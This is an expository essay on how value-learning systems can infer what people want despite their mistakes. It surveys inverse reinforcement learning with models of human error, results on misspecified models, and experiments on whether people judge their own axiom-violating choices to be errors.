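In one test, a figure in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It spends a key on the first door without first collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People who watched recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the figure could no longer reach the gem. A noisily rational model is built on the assumption that people plan across the whole maze, so its estimate shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The model with short-sighted planning gave the same answer as the people, and over 16 scenes its judgements had a correlation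 of 0.87 with theirs.

In the other test, a figure stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When it stacked "paer", people took this for a misspelling of "pear", and the new model also inferred "pear". The noisily rational model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with human judgements, although simpler models did slightly better on plain slips of the hand.

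The model and the human observers had the same list of five English words as possible goals. An admirer of the Italian composer Ferdinando Paer who spelt out "Paer" would have looked to all of them like someone who couldn't spell "pear". If the admirer had then walked away satisfied, that would have been evidence of a different goal, but the model didn't have that goal on its list.

Designers have since modelled more kinds of human error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* continues the work on limited planning, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who fail to notice things. The second paper compares its method with an ordinary learner that assumes full attention but can add a bonus for driving over ice. Such a learner could fit an inattentive driver's behaviour quite well by inferring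 that the driver likes ice.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider whether an apparent mistake reflects missing data. A doctor may have noticed something about a patient that nobody wrote down, so a good decision looks poor in the data. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. This is charitable to the person, but it could credit them with the wrong reason. If a designer had already decided that every saver wants interest, the method might attribute a saver's refusal of interest on religious grounds to private information about the bank.

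Most of these models also treat the person's errors as permanent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for biased or uncertain people assume a fixed policy. A confused saver who reads a bank statement and works out what interest is would violate that assumption, and the resulting change in behavior is some of the best evidence a learner could get that the saver had been mistaken.

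### Learning the errors from data

A designer who gives a learner the wrong account of human error can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner whose only model of error was hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

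Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without assumptions, so Shah's team assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the sign flip, in which a person pursues the opposite of what they value and so always fails to get what they value. To exclude it, they also assumed either that the person plans close to optimally or that the person's reward function is already known for some of the tasks.

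Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner trains the network to reproduce what the person did in those tasks. It then freezes the network and adjusts the reward function for each remaining task until the network's output matches the person's behaviour. When no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

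They tested this on twelve simulated people in small mazes. Each person either planned perfectly, discounted hyperbolically (naively or with foresight), looked only a few steps ahead, or was over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types came with and without random noise. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred values.

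| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to optimal, and the learner works out the errors | 86.4% |
| Some rewards are known, and the learner works out the errors | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues thought these gains were small compared with the loss from planning with a neural network. For a person who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9. Their judgement seems too pessimistic, because the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve people in their appendix, failing badly on several of the noisy ones. Learning the errors was worthwhile for a designer who didn't know what kind of person to expect.

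In a further test in the appendix, the learner's average score fell to 2.6 per cent when it skipped the step of imitating a perfect planner. It had found almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their moves better. For the person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves in new mazes, against 63.6 per cent with the step included. This result fits Christiano's earlier argument that predictive accuracy is the wrong test for an account of human error.

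The two extra assumptions lead the learner to misjudge different savers. If it assumes that people are close to optimal, it will tend to treat a persistent refusal as something the saver values, which is right for the religious saver but wrong for the confused one. If it relies on known rewards, it depends on the designers being right about them. If they wrongly assume that everyone in the training tasks wants more money, the learner will fit a planner that treats the religious saver's refusals there as an error about interest, and it will then discount the same refusals everywhere else. Shah and colleagues also accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a saver can misunderstand interest but handle every other decision well.

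### Training on people whose values are known

*Supervised Reward Inference* doesn't use a planner. It trains one network to turn recordings of behaviour into a compact description of the task, and another to predict the reward in any situation from that description. The researchers train both networks by comparing the predicted rewards with rewards they already know. The behaviour doesn't have to be a good attempt at the task, or even an attempt, as long as it is related to the goal in some consistent way.

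The main experiments used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In some recordings the arm circled a point away from the real goal. In others it had to pick up and place an object, but only gestured towards the goal. The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it from 0 (no closer to the goal than at the start) to 1 (goal reached).

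| Task and recorded behaviour | Policy trained on the inferred reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, while circling the wrong point | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Picking and placing, while circling the wrong point | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Picking and placing, with only a gesture | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Standard imitation methods scored zero or less in all three cases. The new method also scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' mazes, but it needs many labels. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, its scores for circling behaviour fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing.

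The paper proves that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the method makes the best possible estimate from the behaviour, which is the average reward among everyone who behaves in the same way. The proof requires new people to come from the same population as the training data. Take the savers who always refuse interest, of whom three in five value it at −2 on principle and two in five value it at +2 but misunderstand it. The average is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2, or −0.4. The method would treat them all as mildly disliking interest, though none of them does. It would keep refusing interest for the confused savers and underestimate how much the refusal matters to the others.

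All of this depends on who supplies the labels. In the experiments a simulator did, and the paper leaves open how to estimate rewards from sources such as human annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why this is difficult with real people. Experimenters who ask people to report their reward functions have to interpret the reports, and if they are wrong about which irrationalities affect them, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". A banking game avoids this problem only because the players are assigned a goal.

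Suppose instead that a bank's staff label its real customers, believing that everybody wants interest. They give every refuser a score of +2, and the network learns that refusing interest is how some people show that they want it. Testing on further customers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same staff would have labelled them too. The method can learn to interpret almost any strange behaviour once someone has labelled it, so it will also reproduce the labeller's prejudices about what the behaviour means.

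### What a known error can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that a learner can often infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it knows how the person goes wrong. Their example is a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges in the same way whether or not they like to go fast. A driver who doesn't plan far ahead tries to overtake the car in front by leaving the road if they like speed, and merges if they don't. In a simulation with four possible sets of values, the learner learned almost nothing from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead. Watching one who planned three steps ahead gave it about as much information as ruling out two of the four.

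Random errors can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational saver always takes the interest account over the plain one, whether it is worth 1 point more to them or 10. A noisily rational saver with β at 1 refuses it 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 point and about once in 22,000 choices when it is 10, so the learner can infer from the refusal rate how strongly the saver prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choices can reveal everything about a person's values in some cases where rational choices reveal nothing. This works only if the learner knows β.

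They also simulated eight kinds of error in small random environments. Seven of them, at some strength, made the simulated people easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

These benefits disappear when the learner assumes the wrong type of error. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could end up further from the truth than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. A learner that expects only noise concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one. But a learner that assumed the right type of error and the wrong strength usually still did better than one that assumed noise.

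In these simulations, though, the learner's list of possible values, which had 64 entries in the random environments, always included the person's real values. The experiments therefore show how well a learner performs with the wrong theory of error when the right values are on its list. A person with an unusual principle may instead be making no error but hold a value that nobody thought to list.

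### How far a small error can spread

No designer will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case it is not. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to their real behaviour in every situation, and the learner can still be wrong about their values by more than half of the largest possible error. The proof uses a hypothetical person who is oddly fond of exactly the actions in the record. Because the range of actions is continuous, these quirks can be narrow enough to leave the person's overall behaviour almost unchanged.

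Hong and colleagues thought such a person was too contrived to worry about, and proved a better bound for smoother behaviour:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the assumed behaviour differs from the real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

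They also bounded D for particular errors. If the person has false beliefs about where actions lead, D is at most the size of the largest false belief multiplied by 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With two actions, R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 400. The bound shrinks steadily as the model improves, but it is too loose to guarantee much in a real case.

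The experiments were more reassuring than the bound. Ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the learner inferred the pad's position from their flying. The people misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position kept falling as the researchers brought the assumed model closer to the way people really flew. But everyone was trying to land on the pad, and the learner was built to assume so. The better bound also assumes that, given the right model of behaviour, the data would identify the person's true values among those the designer has allowed for.

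Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models would still lead to the right values if the learner had unlimited data. Suppose the learner believes that a function f turns values into behaviour, but people really follow a different function g. A person with reward function R behaves as g(R), and the learner settles on a reward function R′ for which

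f(R′) = g(R)

The model tolerates the error if the same behaviour is always optimal under R′ and R. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors. One that assumes noisy rationality does better, because it identifies the best actions correctly as long as the person takes them more often than any others. The confused saver doesn't meet this condition, because they choose the worse account 88 per cent of the time. None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about the person's discount factor or about what the person thinks their actions lead to.

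*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a nearly correct model can fail to give nearly correct values, though the same researchers had expected otherwise in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where exact opposites are 1 apart and the overall size of the rewards doesn't count. If the learner is wrong, however slightly, about what people think their actions lead to, it cannot guarantee that the distance between the reward function it learns and the true one is below one half.

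Suppose two savers are offered an account with a prize draw, and both think the draw pays out half the time, when it pays out 51 per cent of the time. The first values winning at 10 and losing at −10. The second disapproves of gambling and would be ashamed to win and relieved to lose, so he values winning at −10 and losing at 10. Both think the draw is worth zero on average, so they are indifferent to it. But at the true odds, entering is worth 0.2 to the first saver and −0.2 to the second. A learner that sees the same behaviour from both has to draw the same conclusion about both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one.

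Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with values, including noisy rationality, a tiny error about behaviour can reverse the inferred values. A saver who values the interest account 0.01 above the plain one refuses it 49.75 per cent of the time, and a saver who values it 0.01 below refuses it 50.25 per cent of the time. If the learner's model is off by half a percentage point, it can mistake one saver for the other. They point out that their proof needs people who are almost indifferent, and such people may be rare. Mistaking the preferences of someone who hardly cares also does little damage, which makes the result less alarming. The prize draw has small stakes too, which the distance measure ignores.

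*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner with the wrong model of behaviour still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own, so the designer may get no warning of the mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more hopeful result for people who are only slightly mistaken about a task or more erratic than the learner expects. If some reward function close to the true one explains what they do, the learned values will carry over to new environments about as well as the values their behaviour expresses. The confused saver doesn't meet this condition, because the reward function that explains the saver's behaviour puts interest at −2 and the true one puts it at +2.

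### A value missing from the list

A designer who has read about financial literacy might well give a learner a list of errors that includes "misunderstands interest" and a list of values that omits "refuses interest on principle". In the learner's model, every saver therefore values the interest account 2 points above the plain one. As before, savers who understand interest refuse the account 12 per cent of the time, and those who think interest is a charge refuse it 88 per cent of the time. The learner's initial estimate is that 2 per cent of savers have this misunderstanding. Each refusal by the religious saver multiplies the learner's odds of a misunderstanding by about 7.4.

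| Refusals in a row | Learner's probability that the saver misunderstands interest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

The saver hasn't misunderstood anything, but further refusals make the learner more certain of a misunderstanding. Checking the learner's predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the saver refuses about 88 per cent of the time, as it predicts. The earlier learner whose list left out the misunderstanding made the opposite mistake with almost the same confidence.

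The obvious next step is to explain interest to the saver and see what they do. Suppose the learner assumes that an explanation works for nine confused savers out of ten. The religious saver, who already understood interest, hears the explanation and refuses interest another five times. The learner can account for this in only two ways. Either the saver now understands interest and has clicked wrongly five times in a row, or the explanation didn't work. The learner will assign a probability of 99.96 per cent to the second, and will probably offer a simpler explanation.

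If the learner's list also includes the principle, with the earlier odds of 3 to 2 in its favour over a misunderstanding, the first five refusals leave those odds unchanged. The explanation would have cleared up most misunderstandings, so five more refusals after it raise the odds to 15 to 1, and the learner is about 94 per cent sure that the saver objects on principle. The saver does exactly the same things in both versions, so the explanation is a good test only if the learner can recognise continued refusal as evidence of a principle.

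Letting the learner invent new values whenever its list fits badly wouldn't guard against the omission here, because the list fits well. If the learner could invent values freely, it could also explain the confused saver's refusals by a dislike of interest, and would again be treating a misunderstanding as a principle. The designer has to decide how readily the learner should infer a value that isn't on its list, and can't work that out from the saver's choices.

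## Asking people which of their choices were mistakes

A designer who can't tell from the saver's choices whether a refusal was a mistake could ask the saver. By Armstrong's argument, the answer is more behaviour, which the learner still has to interpret. But interpreting it may take only a modest normative assumption: someone who sees a principle they endorse next to a choice that breaks it can probably judge the choice better than when they made it. Economists have used this assumption to study whether people violate the standard rules of decision theory by mistake.

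### Allais's choices

The dispute goes back to 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put some lottery choices to Leonard Savage, and Savage's answers contradicted his own theory of rational choice. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, use a small-stakes problem of the same kind, with two choices:

- $23 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of $30;
- a 20 per cent chance of $23, or a 16 per cent chance of $30.

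People often choose a certain $23 over an 80 per cent chance of $30, but then prefer a 16 per cent chance of $30 to a 20 per cent chance of $23. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which option a person prefers. Here the third lottery always pays nothing. If each original option is played with a one-in-five chance and replaced by this lottery otherwise, the certain $23 becomes a 20 per cent chance of $23, and the 80 per cent chance of $30 becomes a 16 per cent chance.

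To see the conflict in numbers, let u(x) be the value of winning x dollars, with u(0) = 0. Someone who takes the certain $23 must have

u(23) > 0.8 × u(30)

and dividing both sides by five gives

0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30)

so this person should also prefer the 20 per cent chance of $23. No values for the two prizes fit the common pair of answers. Bernheim and colleagues offered several versions with different odds. People chose the safer option 74 per cent of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often when neither option was.

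Savage thought again, changed his answers, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, since people may value certainty in itself. As with the Russian roulette puzzle, what a value learner should do about such choices depends on whether Savage or Allais was right.

### Arguments that persuade in both directions

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to settle the question by giving participants who had violated the axiom a case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it Allais's case for violating it. Everyone then chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the study had only 29 participants and no money at stake, but that later experiments with real payments supported its result.

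In one of these later experiments, 147 people chose between lotteries that paid the same on 75 of 100 tickets, so by the axiom those tickets should not have affected their choices. At first, 60 people violated the axiom and 87 obeyed it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it and 33 of the 87 switched to violating it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

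The argument for the axiom persuaded about half the violators, but Allais's argument against it persuaded more than a third of the people who had started out obeying it. An experimenter who had presented only the argument for the axiom might well have concluded that the violators who changed their minds had been making a mistake. The leaflet that persuades a saver to take interest raises the same difficulty. A change of mind after hearing an argument shows that the argument was persuasive, and people can be persuaded by arguments for incompatible conclusions.

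The arguments did change which violations people made. Before reading them, people broke the axiom in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators made the pair of choices that Allais had defended. Few people kept to the opposite pair, which nobody had defended. This is roughly what we would expect if many of the original violations were slips and some of the later ones were positions people had thought through.

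### Confronting people with their own principles

People may also give in to an argument because an expert makes it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by confronting people only with principles they had already endorsed. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages.

In the first stage, participants saw rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries that could pay between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If the researchers drew that decision for payment, they applied the rule to actual lotteries and paid the participant whatever resulted. Participants could therefore cost themselves money by handing a choice to a rule they disagreed with.

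Six of the rules were standard axioms and six were "control" axioms, which reversed them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets A rather than C, while under the reversed rule they get C. Anyone who chose rules just to please the experimenter, or to avoid making decisions, should have chosen the reversed ones too. Participants chose the standard axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 per cent.

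In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had picked because they expected them to produce violations. Participants broke axioms they had endorsed 30 per cent of the time and axioms they hadn't endorsed 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A value learner given only the lottery choices could not have identified who had endorsed an axiom.

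In the third stage, the researchers put each broken axiom on a screen next to the choices that broke it, and explained the conflict in neutral language. Participants could change their choices, give up the axiom, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could affect their pay. There were 468 conflicts:

- In 47 per cent, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom.
- In 13 per cent, they gave up the axiom and kept their choices.
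- In 37 per cent, they left the conflict standing.

The remaining few changed both or made new choices that still broke the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret each resolved conflict as a mistake the participant had recognised, usually in the lottery choice. When participants gave up the axiom, the mistake was in the principle, so the procedure can in theory detect mistaken principles as well as mistaken choices.

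The reversed axioms provide a check on this interpretation. When participants had endorsed a reversed axiom and then broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts and gave it up in 35 per cent. So people were more willing to give up a silly rule than a sensible one, but they still sometimes changed their choices to obey the silly one. Some revisions towards the real axioms presumably came from the same readiness to comply.

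### Which axioms people revise towards

The averages conceal large differences between the axioms.

| Axiom | Changed choices to fit it | Gave it up | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the reversed axiom (number of conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% (22) |
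| Consistency: if you pick A over B once, do so every time | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% (7) |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change which you pick | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% (8) |
| Independence: mixing the same lottery into both options doesn't change which you pick | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% (29) |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% (16) |

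Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data. They objected that the original tests treated several decisions by one person as independent, and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. After correcting for both problems, they still found that, overall, people revised more towards the real axioms than towards the reversed ones. But when they tested each axiom separately, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that people see violations of only these two axioms as mistakes.

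This conclusion is too strong for some of the other four. Few people endorsed the reversed version of consistency, so there were only seven conflicts with it, and a comparison with seven cases can easily miss a real difference. Bayle and colleagues want a larger test of consistency.

The evidence on the independence axiom is better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. These participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, the same rate as for the reversed axiom. People who endorsed the reversed axiom tended to have understood the instructions less well, so the two groups aren't quite comparable. Even so, these revisions are weak evidence that people recognised their Allais-type choices as errors.

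Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants who had endorsed and broken the axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed axiom. This confirms the original result, but the standardised effect was less than half as large as in the laboratory. If the correction rate for the reversed axiom shows how often people will go along with any rule, about a third of the corrections towards the real axiom might be mere compliance. Online participants may also have paid little attention, since 51 per cent endorsed the reversed axiom.

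### What a refusal to revise means

Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons people keep violating the independence axiom after someone points out the conflict. They may reject the axiom, or they may not see that their choices break it, because the axiom involves combining probabilities.

Tiredness may also explain why participants left some conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though this increase could be chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, so they endorsed more rules and faced more conflicts. There, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

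In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90 per cent of participants endorsed dominance, more than endorsed any other axiom, but they left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. This looks like a clear case of people failing to see the conflict, because it is hard to think of a reason for wanting a lottery with worse odds.

Herweg and colleagues supply one. In one of their problems, a number from 1 to 100 determines what both lotteries pay:

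| | 18% of numbers | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9, against 58 per cent for Lottery 2, so Lottery 1 dominates. But someone who chooses it has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and learning that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret more than smaller disappointments might deliberately choose Lottery 2.

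In formats that showed what both lotteries paid on each number, 52 per cent of Herweg and colleagues' participants violated dominance at least once. The researchers gave the same problems to another 112 people in a format that listed each lottery's prizes in increasing order with their probabilities, and nobody violated it. The simpler list may have let people see which lottery was better, or it may have hidden the possible regret that the other formats made obvious, so the difference in results doesn't show whether the violations were errors.

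### Counting the people who never endorsed the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, which excluded anyone who rejected the axiom and broke it on purpose. To include such people, Herweg and colleagues modified the experiment and ran it with 237 participants in Bonn, not counting those who saw the simpler lists. They left out the reversed axioms, in case these had made the real ones look better by comparison. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let everyone revise all the choices relating to an axiom at once, whether or not there was a conflict.

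Endorsement fell to between 40 and 83 per cent, depending on the axiom. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing and obeying the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. About 70 per cent of the clear-cut violations were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes, nearly the reverse of what Nielsen and Rehbeck had found. When Herweg and colleagues excluded everyone who hadn't endorsed the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from whether to count people who hadn't endorsed the axiom at the start.

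Herweg and colleagues are right that leaving out people who reject an axiom makes violations look more like mistakes. But their own definition probably counts too many violations as intentional. It includes every participant who declined a choice assistant, broke the axiom and then changed nothing, including any who never understood the axiom. Declining the assistant isn't strong evidence of rejecting the axiom because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the decision.

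### Smaller steps, and reasons for revising

If people keep violating an axiom because they can't follow it, dividing it into simpler parts should help. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, broke the independence axiom into six small steps, each of which requires people to give the same answer when a choice is presented in two different ways. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them pairs of their answers and asked whether it made sense for the two to differ. About half the pairs were placebos, in which the answers agreed.

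Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0 per cent of their inconsistent pairs and only 1.9 per cent of the placebos. Their rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible cases to 8.4 per cent by the end of the second session. This is far more correction than the other experiments found for the full independence axiom, which suggests that many people who leave such conflicts unresolved have not understood them. The choices were hypothetical, though, so students lost nothing by keeping or abandoning an inconsistent answer.

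On one of the six steps, unlike the others, students who had answered inconsistently were no more consistent after reconsidering. Students chose between two investments, and elsewhere made the same choice with other branches of a decision tree greyed out, to show what could have happened earlier but hadn't. By the axiom, these lost possibilities should make no difference, but some students answered differently in the two cases. Benjamin and colleagues connect this with regret, or with judging an outcome against what might have been. An inconsistency that persists through several rounds of simple explanation, while the same people correct their other inconsistencies, is a better candidate for a real value than one that persists after a single confusing screen.

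The placebos show that students weren't just changing answers because someone had asked about them. They don't rule out embarrassment, since only the inconsistent pairs gave students anything to be embarrassed about. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked some students why they had revised. The possible answers included that they had made a mistake at first, that all the questions had changed what they wanted, and that they had tried to please the experimenters.

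They count both the mistake and the change in what the student wanted as support for the axiom. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a value learner needs to distinguish them. If the student made a mistake, the original choice was poor evidence of what the student wanted even at the time. If the questions changed what the student wanted, the original choice was good evidence that is now out of date, and the learner has helped create the preference it was meant to discover.

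People may also use a rule as a tiebreaker. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. This person may have had no settled preference to get wrong. In the online experiment, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to give it up, while people who did better were about equally likely to do either. If people revised their choices mostly because they had thought carefully about the axiom, we would expect the more reflective group to side with it more often.

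### Misdescribing the options

Bernheim and colleagues instead call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. The main sign of an improvable choice is that the person misdescribes the options to themselves. This criterion is close to Hume's standard, on which the fault lies in a belief, and it doesn't require the person to have endorsed any axiom.

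To apply it, they asked 999 people online to make 20 choices each between bags of coloured tickets, and to fill in a table for each bag showing the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. Some people filled in the tables before choosing and others afterwards. Among those who did so before, 11 per cent of the tables for risky choices contained an error. The Allais pattern, a shift away from the safer option, was 15 percentage points when people had described the bags correctly and 8 points when they hadn't. If the pattern came from misunderstanding the bags, it should have been stronger when the tables were wrong, so by this criterion there is no reason to think it is a mistake.

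But the tables don't reveal every error. Bernheim and colleagues included tasks without risk, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount and people only had to find the bag that paid more. About a quarter of the wrong answers came from people who had filled in the table correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their own arithmetic and picked the bag that needed no calculation.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't reliably identify their mistakes, because people who report doubts about a risky choice usually don't mean that they chose badly. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people to rate possible reasons for their doubts, the top-rated reason in half of the cases was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble. Choices that people made with little confidence also showed the reverse of the Allais pattern. A learner that discarded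 these choices as unreliable would have even stronger evidence that people value certainty.

The table method would work well for the saver who thinks interest is a charge. Asked what each account would pay after a year, this saver would write a smaller balance for the interest account, and the bank's terms would show that this is wrong. The religious saver would fill in the same table correctly. But so would the saver who refuses interest to help borrowers, unless the table included a line for what borrowers owe. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. People care about different features of a choice, so a researcher may leave out a relevant feature and miss errors about it, or ask about an irrelevant one and find errors that don't matter.

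The criterion also can't identify a mistaken fundamental value. Bernheim and colleagues consider the claim that people give too little weight to their health when they buy sugary drinks. A researcher could show that buyers overlook or underestimate the health risks. But if a buyer knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, Bernheim and colleagues see no way to prove that judgement wrong by citing facts the buyer already accepts.

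### From lotteries to moral principles

All these experiments concern principles of consistency in choices about money. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method for other kinds of rules, including those for combining many people's preferences into a group decision. Applying it to a saver's moral principles would be an extrapolation, and parts of the design would be hard to adapt.

Take the saver who refuses interest out of concern for borrowers but owns shares in a payday lender. An assistant using Nielsen and Rehbeck's method would show the saver the principle and the shares together, and let the saver sell the shares, give up the principle or keep both. That seems fairer than dismissing the concern as a pretence. But people would probably be more embarrassed by hypocrisy than by inconsistent lottery choices, so selling the shares would be weaker evidence of a mistake than revising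 a lottery choice.

The reversed axioms would be hard to replace in a test of moral principles. They measure compliance because hardly anyone could sincerely want to follow them, but the reverse of a moral principle is often a principle that other people hold. For example, plenty of investors think it is fine to profit from lending, so a saver who endorsed that rule might be sincere.

The method also needs a conflict that the saver can recognise. The religious saver who always refuses interest has made no conflicting choices. The confused saver, who wants to avoid charges and refuses interest, sees no conflict until someone explains what interest is. It may also be unclear whether a choice breaks a moral principle, whereas whether a set of lottery choices breaks transitivity can be checked by logic. With the account that pays a "reward", for example, an assistant would first have to decide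 whether there was a conflict to report, and the religious saver might disagree with its decision.

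## What a person would want after ideal reflection

What the religious saver says about the "reward" account may depend on who asks, what the saver has just read and how tired the saver is. Many philosophers therefore judge principles by what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. They call this an idealised preference. On this view, a principle is mistaken if the person would drop it under those conditions. The standard suits a value learner because it starts from the person's own outlook but still allows that the person may be wrong.

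### Six versions of the test

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. In later work he contrasted actual with informed preferences. The test leaves a person's basic tastes as they are. The confused saver truly prefers to take interest, and the religious saver probably still refuses it, unless a designer decides that devotion is a poor state of mind for rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice when adding up preferences to measure social welfare. Because this exclusion is a separate step, cruelty could be the coherent Caligula's true preference and still be left out of the total.

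In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect a desire, with nobody applying praise, blame or authority. Brandt counts a desire that survives this as rational. He holds the person's psychology fixed, including how slowly old habits fade, which has odd results. He accepted that a desire no amount of information can remove counts as rational, so a confused saver whose dislike of interest outlasted the misunderstanding would pass the test. A religious saver who thought every day about what the lost money could have bought might eventually give in without having learned anything new.

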